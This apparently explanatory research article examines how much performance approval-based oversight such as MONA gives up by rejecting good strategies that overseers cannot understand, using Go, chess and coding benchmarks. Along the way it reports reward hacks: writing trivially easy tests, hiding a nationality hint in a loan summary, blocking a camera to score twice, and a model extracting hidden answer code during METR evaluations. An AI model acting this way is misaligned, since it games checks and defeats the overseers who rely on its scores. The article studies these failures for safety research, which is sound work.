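# Measuring what oversight loses by rejecting strategies the overseer cannot understand

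## How approval-based training works and why it turns down some good strategies

Approval-based training rewards an AI system's actions according to how good an overseer predicts they will be, rather than how they turn out. The overseer can be a person, a panel or another AI model. Researchers proposed this training as a safeguard, because a system that earns reward only for steps the overseer expects to help has little reason to learn harmful plans that the overseer cannot follow. But when the overseer cannot see the point of a plan, the training rejects it even if it would have worked. How much performance this loses is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because nobody sees the results of plans that were never tried.

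### Rewards and how they go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. Usually the reward depends on results, such as winning a game or writing a program that passes its tests. This is called outcome-based training, and its main strength is that nobody has to know beforehand how to get the result.

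Its weakness is that the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) classify reward hacking by how many steps it takes. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps that earn a high reward together but would not separately.

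One of their test cases shows how this can happen. A language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and is rewarded when the code passes those tests. A checker scores whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The model therefore gains by writing correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passes them. Someone who looked only at the tests would find no errors in them.

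Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. That works only as long as someone notices.

### The two objectives

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it is meant for cases where nobody would notice. Suppose a task runs over steps numbered up to $T$. At step $i$ the agent is in situation $s_i$, takes an action $a$ and receives reward $r(s_i,a)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that chooses

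$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways things might unfold, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. The foresight is all in the sum. An action with no immediate payoff gets credit for whatever it makes possible later, whether or not any person understands the connection. MONA deletes the sum and puts a forecast in its place:

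$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

The term $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward. The term $r^{A}$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted ("myopic") and the overseer does the looking ahead. In the programming case, easy tests raise the reward for the code that comes later, and ordinary reinforcement learning passes that gain back to the test-writing step. MONA does not pass it back, so the trick earns nothing at the moment when the agent would have to set it up. (In the experiments ordinary training learned the trick and MONA did not.)

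This works only if $r^{A}$ does not depend on observing what the action led to; otherwise, outcomes affect the reward again. Under that condition, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. It still has an incentive to make the present action look good, so MONA does not protect against single-step reward hacking. In an intermediate version, the agent optimises real rewards over the next $M$ steps and relies on approval for everything beyond them. As $M$ grows, this turns into ordinary reinforcement learning.

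Two further results in the paper, both assuming perfect optimisation, show where the loss comes from. If $r^{A}$ equals the value that an ideal player would go on to obtain, MONA finds the best possible policy. If $r^{A}$ equals the value that some expert would obtain by carrying on in their own way, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the best action given expert play afterwards. Approval-based training can therefore do better than copying the expert. It loses to outcome-based training only when $r^{A}$ falls short of the true best value in a way that changes the ranking of the options, as when the overseer underrates a strange good action relative to a familiar mediocre one. Underrating every action by the same amount causes no loss because the ranking stays the same.

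### Where the idea comes from

Farquhar and colleagues trace their notion of approval to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent therefore takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so its choices are limited by whichever of the two is the worse judge.

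Approval-based training is limited by what the overseer can judge, which may be more than the overseer could invent. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examined a version in which the human overseer can consult the model while rating its answers. He argued that if people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, a model in training for approval might come up with ideas that no human would have had. It might also come up with bad ideas that sound convincing. The overseer can therefore refuse a good idea (false rejection) or approve a bad one (false acceptance), and a change that reduces one error may well increase the other.

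### Six ways to construct approval

The formula does not specify where $r^{A}$ comes from, and that choice determines which good strategies are accepted. Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions, roughly from safest to least safe. They describe them mostly by the reward hacks each one blocks or allows, but we can infer from how each one works which strategies it would reject.

In the strictest version of approval-based training, the overseer imagines taking over after the agent's action and finishing the task in their own way, and approves the action if it would help them do so. This rules out any good first action that depends on follow-up the overseer couldn't carry out, even when the overseer fully understands the plan. For example, an agent that could read ten thousand court filings overnight would get no approval for fetching them if the overseer had to imagine reading them all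 alone.

Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, since evaluating a plan is easier than carrying one out. In the version they used in their main experiments, and expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be given that the agent will carry on, without seeing what the agent then does. This overseer approves the court filings but rejects unfamiliar valid strategies, which reach the goal by legitimate means but whose point the overseer cannot see in advance. Some of these strategies can still win approval, because an agent could come up with a novel strategy and explain to people why it would work, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out in a companion blog post, also called *MONA*. The paper cautions that letting the agent argue for its action can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

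The overseer can also hand the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a commissioned research team. Oversight then loses only the good strategies that the predictor cannot understand either. But the predictor may correctly forecast a high reward for a strategy that earns it by hacking. In another of the paper's test cases, an agent is supposed to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The case is built so that nationality perfectly predicts the right answer, so the agent can earn more reward by hiding a hint about it in the summary. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hint and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack.

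In the remaining constructions, someone carries out the plan. The overseer may finish the task, in a high-fidelity simulator or in the real environment, and base the approval on the result. An action whose benefit would have surprised the overseer can now pass, if the benefit appears when the overseer finishes the task in their own way. Actions that help only when followed by steps the overseer would never take still fail. The agent can also earn approval by nudging the overseer into unknowingly completing a reward hack. A fixed model that stood in for the overseer in the loan task had this weakness.

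If the agent itself finishes the task in the simulator, the overseer can judge the plan by its consequences without understanding it. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning, and no strategy fails for being strange. With an imperfect one, strategies get no credit if they depend on something the simulator leaves out, such as a negotiating tactic that works on real people but fails on simulated ones. In the extreme case, the overseer plays the whole trajectory out in the real environment and feeds the final reward back into training. This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it rejects no strategy that ordinary training would reward, but it also provides no protection.

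### Move 37

The best-known case of a strong move that experts misjudged comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo had learned first from thousands of expert games and then, according to Google DeepMind, by playing against different versions of itself. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, contrary to what Go teachers taught.

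One commentator double-checked his screens in case AlphaGo's move was a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*), and he went on to lose the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes that professional commentators at first thought the move was an error, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Later software broadly supports the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the position with KataGo, a newer Go program, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

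Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a figure that came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It estimates how rarely a person would choose the move, not how often a person would reject it after seeing it played. It also doesn't measure the move's strength, since plenty of terrible moves must be just as rare. Google gave the same odds for a move that a human did play, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

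For approval-based training, the commentators' first reaction is the better evidence. They were strong players looking at the actual move, and they mistook it for a blunder, which shows that experts can badly misjudge a strong move beforehand. But they were judging live, with no explanation from the program, so their reaction is a poor guide to what a patient overseer with good tools would have said, and anyone with KataGo would probably have approved the move.

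Move 37 cannot show how often this happens, because people remember it for having won. To estimate a rate, someone would have to collect surprising moves before knowing how they turned out, then count the mistakes as well as the brilliant ones. More anecdotes of the same kind do not help much. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which the program laid six stones along the second line, where, according to a Go saying, there is "only defeat", and came out with a winning advantage. Baker and Fan write that most players would have rejected this line of play in an instant. Their example makes move 37 look less like a freak event, but Baker worked at DeepMind and the two were picking out the program's innovations, so theirs is also a list of successes. It is also unclear how much move 37 was worth, because nobody knows how the game would have gone if AlphaGo had played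 what a professional would have played.

Farquhar and colleagues cite the Go move as a limitation of their own method. They write that it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA" because the foresight behind it surprised people. That seems right when approval is based on a human forecast. It is less clear for looser ways of constructing approval. The rules of Go make a perfect simulator, so an agent could have finished the game there and earned approval for the move without anyone understanding it.

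Go is also an unusually easy case because its reward is exactly right, so a baffling move that leads to a win can be taken as a good one. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score might be a discovery or might be exploiting the error. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people cannot be relied on to tell which, or even to notice that the question arises. They describe a trade-off between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions do good. They did not measure where the six constructions fall on that trade-off in a realistic setting, and left that to later work.

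## Defining the loss so that it can be measured

Placing a method on that trade-off requires measuring the loss from the good strategies it rejects. This loss could mean how often the overseer rejects good strategies, how much those strategies were worth, or how much worse a system performs after training on approval. These measures can differ greatly, since an overseer could lose a great deal by rejecting one strange good strategy, or almost nothing by rejecting most of those it sees.

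### Rejection rate and value forgone

The false rejection rate is the share of good strategies that the overseer turns down. For unfamiliar valid strategies it is

$$q_U=\frac{\text{unfamiliar valid strategies rejected}}{\text{unfamiliar valid strategies proposed}}$$

The value forgone is the gain that the rejected strategies would have brought over what happened instead. Calculating it takes a trusted measure, meaning a way of finding out whether a strategy was good that does not depend on the overseer under test. If $v(x)$ is the value of strategy $x$ on that measure, $b(x)$ is whatever the system does when the overseer refuses $x$, and $R$ is the set of refused valid strategies, then

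$$F=\sum_{x\in R}\big(v(x)-v(b(x))\big)$$

Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 proposals, and 300 of them are unfamiliar. Of the unfamiliar ones, 200 are valid and each worth 5 points more than the alternative, and 100 are harmful and would each do 40 points of damage. The overseer rejects 70% of the valid ones and 90% of the harmful ones. The 140 false rejections forgo 700 points, and the 90 correct rejections avoid 3,600 points of harm, for a net benefit of 2,900 points. Rejecting every unfamiliar proposal would do slightly better, forgoing 1,000 points and avoiding 4,000, for a net benefit of 3,000. How readily the overseer should reject unfamiliar proposals depends on a break-even rule between loss and harm.

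The overseer rejects 70% of the unfamiliar valid strategies, but other rates computed from these numbers can easily misstate that loss. Overall accuracy would barely reflect the 140 false rejections, because they are only 1.4% of all the overseer's decisions. In an audit of only the rejected unfamiliar proposals, 140 out of 230, or 61%, would be good, but that figure depends on how many bad proposals came in. With 1,000 harmful proposals instead of 100, it would drop to 13%, even though the overseer would still be rejecting 70% of the unfamiliar valid strategies.

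Not all of the 700 points are due to a lack of understanding, because overseers also reject good ideas they understand perfectly well, through haste or bad luck. Suppose the overseer rejects 10% of familiar strategies that are just as good. At that rate it would have refused 20 of the 200 unfamiliar ones anyway, at a cost of 100 points. Writing $q_F$ for the familiar rate, $N$ for the number of unfamiliar valid strategies and $g$ for the gain from each, the part due to lack of understanding is

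$$N g\,(q_U-q_F)=200\times 5\times(0.7-0.1)=600$$

This works only if the two groups are alike in other ways. If the unfamiliar proposals are also longer or worse written, some of the 600 points are due to their length or writing quality.

The example gives every strategy the same value, but real strategies will vary. Suppose that 190 of the 200 were worth 1 point each and the other 10 were worth 81 each. The average is still 5. An overseer who rejects 140 of them loses 940 points if the rejects include all ten 81-point strategies, and only 140 points if they include none. The false rejection rate is 70% either way. Adding up the gains can also overstate the loss when proposals compete, because an overseer who rejects five good fixes for the same bug loses the value of only one.

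### The training gap and retained gain

Both quantities assume a fixed list of proposals, but training changes the list. A system that gets no reward for a strange first step stops proposing it, and so never discovers the later steps that only make sense after it. The loss can then grow well beyond what was lost in the first refusals. It can also shrink if the system finds a familiar way to reach the same result or learns to explain itself better.

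The training gap captures the net effect. A researcher trains one copy of a model on outcomes and another on approval, with equal resources, and compares their average scores $J$ on the trusted measure:

$$G=J(\pi_{\text{out}})-J(\pi_{\text{app}})$$

A gap of 10 points is large if outcome-based training gained 12 points and small if it gained 200. Retained gain puts the gap in proportion, using the score of the untrained model $\pi_0$ as the starting point:

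$$\text{retained gain}=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{app}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{out}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

If the untrained model scores 40, the outcome-trained one 80 and the approval-trained one 70, the training gap is 10 points and the retained gain is 75%.

Burns and colleagues defined a ratio of the same form in 2023, the "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses. It applies when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. It is measured from the weaker model's score, so any positive result means that the strong model outperforms its supervisor. Retained gain starts from the untrained model's score, so a system can retain 75% of the gain and still be worse at the task than its overseer.

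The definition of "equal resources" also needs care. Farquhar and colleagues gave both of their agents the same reward at every step, and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. This isolates the effect of short-sighted optimisation, but their ordinary agent also received something like approval along the way, so the experiment does not quite compare outcomes alone with approval alone.

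Even a fair comparison mixes several causes. Approval-based training might fall behind because the overseer does not understand good strategies, or because the training procedure itself learns less well. A third run can separate them, if a researcher can supply near-perfect approval:

$$G=\big[J(\pi_{\text{out}})-J(\pi_{\text{ideal}})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{\text{ideal}})-J(\pi_{\text{app}})\big]$$

In theory, ideal approval leaves no gap, so any gap in the first bracket comes from the procedure, and the gap in the second comes from the overseer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes the same kind of split for reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. With the paper's best method, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels in one domain scored 5.45 points lower in other domains than a model trained on correct labels from those domains. Comparing both with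 an extra model, trained on correct labels from the original domain, showed that 5.22 of those points came from the change of domain and only 0.23 from the weak supervision. Without the extra model, readers might have attributed the whole gap to the weak supervision.

### The cost of obeying an imperfect human

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out a close relative of value forgone. In their model a human and a robot want the same thing, but only the human knows exactly what it is. In round $n$, in situation $s_n$, the human gives an order $o_n$. The robot knows the history $h$ of situations and orders, and either obeys or does something else. The human is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward the robot can expect from its own choice:

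$$\Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n,\pi_R(h))-R(s_n,o_n)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\pi_R$ is the robot's policy. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any positive advantage another robot could reach is value the owner gives up by insisting on obedience. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best possible inference from the orders never does worse, on average, than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the human always gives the best order. The more mistakes the human makes, the larger the eventual advantage, but it also takes longer to appear because bad orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

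In approval-based training, this corresponds to an overseer who rejects everything they would not have chosen themselves, which is stricter than most versions of approval.

The proofs assume that the robot has a correct picture of what a human might care about. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots that were missing some of the relevant features, the advantage could turn negative, and the robots disobeyed more often than they should have. Such a robot could not find the problem by checking its own estimates, because it always picks the action it rates highest and so never estimates a loss from disobeying. A robot using one of the simpler inference methods should agree with nearly every first order it receives, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing from its model, though this is only a partial warning sign. The researchers could measure the true advantage only because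 they had written the human's preferences into the simulation.

### Why observed reward overstates the loss

Outside a simulation, developers mostly see the reward that the system earned. Suppose observed reward is made up of real performance $J$ and an extra amount $H$ that comes from reward hacking, both on the same scale. Then

$$\text{gap in observed reward}=G+\big(H_{\text{out}}-H_{\text{app}}\big)$$

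Approval-based training is meant to reduce $H$. The better it does so, the worse it looks on observed reward.

In the programming case from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent could write easy tests for its own code. The agent given ordinary training earned more observed reward, so the observed gap was positive. But the agent trained with MONA wrote better code according to high-quality tests that neither agent had seen, so the training gap was negative.

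Their loan case, where the agent was supposed to ignore nationality, is harder because an agent can make more correct decisions by using it. The legitimate clue, an applicant's cash flow, pointed to the right decision only 70% of the time. The MONA agent did about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and the ordinary agent did better. Scoring both against the correct decisions would therefore show a loss, although MONA had given up nothing legitimate. To address this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and scored the agents again. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

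*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a third case, in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the MONA researchers' released data, ordinary training produced the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time and the hack 91.5%. With ideal approval, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time and never hacked. The training gap on intended behaviour is therefore minus 92 percentage points.

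Heath then replaced ideal approval with a simple learned predictor. The best run never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The figure for ordinary training was 7.7%, so the retained gain could exceed 100% even though the agent usually failed. This ratio is meaningless when outcome-based training has barely improved the trusted score. The amount of training also differed greatly, at 1,536 steps against about a million. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

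A hack may be hard to score even after someone has caught it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was this wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

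Counting hacks as failures seems the best of these options for measuring a training gap, since it scores what the trained system does. But it may understate what outcome-based training could have achieved, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

### Choosing a trusted measure

No trusted measure is perfect, and some give only a pass or a fail. Pass/fail results are enough to calculate a false rejection rate, but calculating the value forgone also requires someone to decide how much each pass was worth.

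| Trusted measure | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | A value for every move | Exists only for games, and assumes engine-strength play afterwards |
| Hidden tests | Pass or fail | Can fail correct work and pass incomplete work |
| Machine-checked proof | Pass or fail, with almost no errors | Covers only the formal statement, which may not be what people meant |
| Later outcome | A value in real units | Slow, affected by luck, and missing for rejected strategies unless someone runs trials of them |
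| Expert panel | A rating of almost anything | May share the overseer's blind spots |

Hidden tests are the usual choice in programming, and they catch failures that visible tests miss. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, both weak and strong models scored near the top on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests separated them. Even the strongest models had a gap between the two scores, though it was the smallest. Hidden tests can also miss failures. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, reports three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general.

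The opposite error matters more for measuring false rejection. Test writers often start from one human solution, so their tests may fail a correct solution that takes another form. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark, in which models fix real bugs. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so many valid solutions crashed before the tests could check them.

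Overly strict tests tend to hide the loss, because they fail some valid but unfamiliar strategies, and a measurer who relies on them then credits the overseer for rejecting those strategies. Tests with low coverage can exaggerate the loss by giving an outcome-trained system credit for unfinished work. The same benchmark can have both faults. In a follow-up audit of a replacement benchmark, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, including some with overly strict tests and some with tests that let incomplete fixes through.

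The history of that first benchmark also shows that expert panels can miss serious flaws. Before its release, three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems for such flaws, and OpenAI kept 500. The later audit, with at least six engineers on each problem, found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 it covered. One of OpenAI's models had failed to solve those 138 consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the flawed problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of it. If the members of a panel judging unfamiliar strategies think like the overseer, they will also reject the same good ideas, and the measured false rejection rate will be close to zero. Panels are more useful when they have something the overseer lacked, such as much more time or knowledge of how the strategy turned out.

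Machine-checked proof avoids most of this, because a computer verifies every step, however strange the argument looks. But the check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, so a trivial lemma and a major result both count as one pass.

### Testing whether the overseer understands

In the example of 10,000 proposals, the strategies were already sorted into familiar and unfamiliar ones. A real study needs a test to sort them, and the right test depends on whether "cannot understand" means that the overseer would not have chosen the strategy, could not predict how it would turn out, or could not explain why it works.

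Choice is the easiest to test. The researcher asks people what they would do and counts a strategy as unfamiliar if hardly anyone picks it. AlphaGo's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 is this kind of figure. But people often understand a good idea as soon as they see it, so this test counts many understandable strategies as unfamiliar. Suppose it added 600 valid strategies to the 200 in the example, and the overseer rejected 10% of the additions. The false rejection rate would fall from 70% to 25%, even though the overseer's judgments hadn't changed.

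Asking for a prediction is closer to asking for approval, since approval is itself a forecast. But if "unfamiliar" means that the overseer underrates the strategy, the test is circular, because the overseer will reject nearly everything in the group by definition. Researchers can avoid this by testing other people of similar skill, or by asking about concrete events ("what will the opponent do next?") instead of overall merit. People can also predict well without understanding the strategy. For example, someone who assumed that every odd-looking AlphaGo move was brilliant would have been right about move 37.

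Asking for an explanation rules out that kind of lucky guess, but it can exclude experts, who often judge well without being able to say why. Other people can give a fluent explanation that is wrong, so somebody has to grade the answers.

Some studies combine these approaches. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched two AI agents in a simulated rescue mission and read explanations of their behaviour. They judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and also chose what the agent would do next if the explanation were true. Collecting both kinds of answer is useful because people can feel they understand an agent and still predict its behaviour wrongly. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) asked people to infer an agent's goal from its actions and found their beliefs to be very noisy,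 so one person's answer about one strategy is weak evidence. A prediction test taken by several people other than the overseer looks like the best way to measure the loss from approval-based training.

Research on "explicable planning", in which a robot tries to do what a human observer expects, offers a more formal definition. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), the robot and the observer may have different models of the task, and the robot's best plan is inexplicable if another plan is better according to the observer's model. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) treats explicability as a matter of degree, using the probability that the plan is among those the observer would consider.

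Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, measured what it costs to meet such expectations. Let $C(\pi,M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, and let $C^*_{M}$ be the lowest possible cost. With $M^R$ for the robot's model, the extra cost of an expected plan is

$$C(\pi,M^R)-C^*_{M^R}$$

The loss is the value given up when an overseer accepts only what they expected. One example is a Mars rover with a storage upgrade, which can photograph a target in one action. A Martian who knows only the old rover expects it to collect and report soil and rock samples first, which takes six actions.

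They also ran a study with 27 people, who judged a robot's routes through a disaster area using an out-of-date map. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the map to make sense to the participants. Plans that matched the old map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16, almost three times as high. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. The ratio is rough, since the averages come from different numbers of cases and not every map had every kind of plan. The extra cost is pure loss only because the robot's map was correct by design. If an AI system might misunderstand the task, some of the apparent savings could be mistakes or hacks.

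The same study shows how a test of understanding can go wrong. Participants won 50 points for correctly saying whether a plan was the best available, and lost 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for requesting an explanation. When the plan was already the best on their own map, they still requested an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the caution encouraged by the scoring and the effort of working out the best route. Counting each request as a failure to understand would have classed about a third of these expected plans as unfamiliar.

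## Measuring the loss in games, where strong play can be recognised

Most of the difficulties of finding a trusted measure do not arise in chess and Go. Programs called "engines" now play both games far better than any human, and they can estimate the chance of winning after any legal move, including moves that no person would consider. A researcher can therefore find out how good a move was even if nobody understands it.

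The engine has to be stronger than the overseer. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out that in Go, a superhuman program can measure how far human decisions fall short of its own, while a program of human strength could not detect an improvement in human play. Game results need no engine, but they are poor evidence about single moves, because a player can make a brilliant move and still lose. They are more useful for comparing whole systems, for example to measure the training gap.

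### How to price a refusal

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a particular chess player, acting as overseer, would reject good moves whose point they cannot see, and how much that would lower the chance of winning. The researcher first samples positions from real games. A random sample gives unbiased averages but may contain few positions where much is at stake. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating in chess, cites earlier evidence that sparse, well-timed engine help can affect results disproportionately. It therefore makes sense to include extra critical positions and give each of them less weight in the averages. Complicated positions probably deserve extra attention too. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) reports that top engines sustain strategic tension for longer than even the best grandmasters, who often have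 to simplify once they leave the openings they have memorised.

In each position, the engine finds the best move and a second model estimates how likely a human is to play it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes one such model, Maia, which learned from human games to predict the moves of players at different skill levels. The researcher might keep moves that have less than a 1% chance of being played, according to the second model, and that improve the chance of winning by at least 3 percentage points over the usual human choice. These are only candidates for unfamiliar valid strategies, and a prediction test with other players of similar skill can show which are actually hard to follow. The second model should match the overseer's skill level, since a grandmaster will see the point of many moves that amateurs almost never play.

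The overseer should see these moves mixed with familiar good moves of similar gain, as a baseline, and with improbable moves that are bad. Without the bad moves, an overseer could get a perfect score by accepting everything that looked odd.

For each position, the overseer first says what they would play, then sees the proposed move and accepts or refuses it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) used this order in an experiment on personal finance. Participants made a choice, then decided whether to take advice from an AI system that was always right, and never learned whether they or the system had been correct. Those who considered themselves expert accepted less of the advice as the session went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own judgement.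 Chess players would probably tire in the same way and refuse more good moves late in a session, so sessions should be short and the order of the positions random.

The loss from refusing a move is the engine's estimate of the winning chance after that move, minus its estimate after the move the overseer would have played. The total loss is the sum of these differences over the good moves that were refused. The researcher should take these estimates from a longer search or a different engine, because selecting the moves that one engine rates highest also tends to select moves it overrates.

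Suppose the sample contains 100 unfamiliar valid moves, and the overseer would have played 5 of them unprompted. When shown the other 95, the overseer accepts 55 and refuses 40, and each refused move is worth 4 points more than the overseer's own. The false rejection rate is 40%, and the value forgone is 160 points, or 1.6 points for each move in the sample. A researcher who recorded only the overseer's own choices might estimate the rejection rate at 95%.

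These prices assume that an engine plays the rest of the game, and a human may not be able to follow up in the same way. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) reports that the lines engines recommend often exceed what most players can manage. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built an assistant that allows for this. It can override a player's move, and it values each possible replacement by

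$$\Delta(s,a)=Q^{H}(s,a)-V^{H}(s)$$

$Q^{H}(s,a)$ is the expected result if the assistant plays move $a$ in position $s$ and the human then carries on, and $V^{H}(s)$ is the expected result if the human plays from $s$ onwards. The researchers estimated both from 256 million positions in online games, then tested the assistant with 20 players in 600 games. Its moves significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players. For high-skill players, they did as well as moves from the chess engine Stockfish.

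It can therefore be right to reject a move if the overseer has to finish the game, even when it would be wrong to reject it if the engine does. For example, a move might raise the chance of winning from 55% to 60% if the engine continues, but lower it from 52% to 48% if the overseer does. In most versions of approval-based training the agent continues, so the engine's chance of winning is the relevant one. The overseer's chance applies to the strictest version, in which the overseer imagines finishing the task alone. The overseer needs to know which situation to judge, or some apparent false rejections will be sensible judgements of the other situation.

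### What copying humans costs

Rewarding a program only for playing what humans play is stricter than requiring human approval, and the best-known measurement of the resulting loss comes from Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a program called AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a tree search used the network to look ahead. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human amateur games.

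The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves. On positions from professional games, it picked the move played 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player was much stronger. It overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

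A difference of about five percentage points in move prediction therefore went with a very large difference in strength. How often a program and a human choose the same move is a poor guide to the value at stake, because a few disagreements may decide the game and many others may hardly matter. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, matched the professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smaller one, even though it was stronger.

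The two measurements describe slightly different players, since the prediction figures are for the network's first choice and the matches also used search. Search made an enormous difference. Without it, the larger network had an Elo rating of 3,055, and with it 5,185. (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.)

The comparison overestimates what approval-based training would lose. The human-trained network learned to copy human moves, but an overseer can approve a move they would never have found.

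Another program in the same paper suggests that limiting a program to human play weakens it far more than starting from human play does. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but first learned from human games and relied on some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. The larger AlphaGo Zero then beat it 89–11, in line with its lead of 327 Elo points. That loss is clear, but much smaller than the 1,446 points separating AlphaGo Zero from the version that beat Lee. It is unclear how much of the 327 points came from the human games and how much from the hand-designed features.

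### Search held close to human play

Between copying people and ignoring them, a program can pay a penalty for straying from human moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested this idea in several games. Their program tries to maximise

$$U(\pi)=u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

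The first term, $u(\pi)$, is the expected result of playing according to policy $\pi$. The policy $\tau$ comes from a model that learned to imitate humans. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ is from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for that distance, so the program imitates $\tau$ when $\lambda$ is very large and only maximises $u(\pi)$ when $\lambda=0$.

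For a single decision in which move $a$ has value $Q(a)$, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

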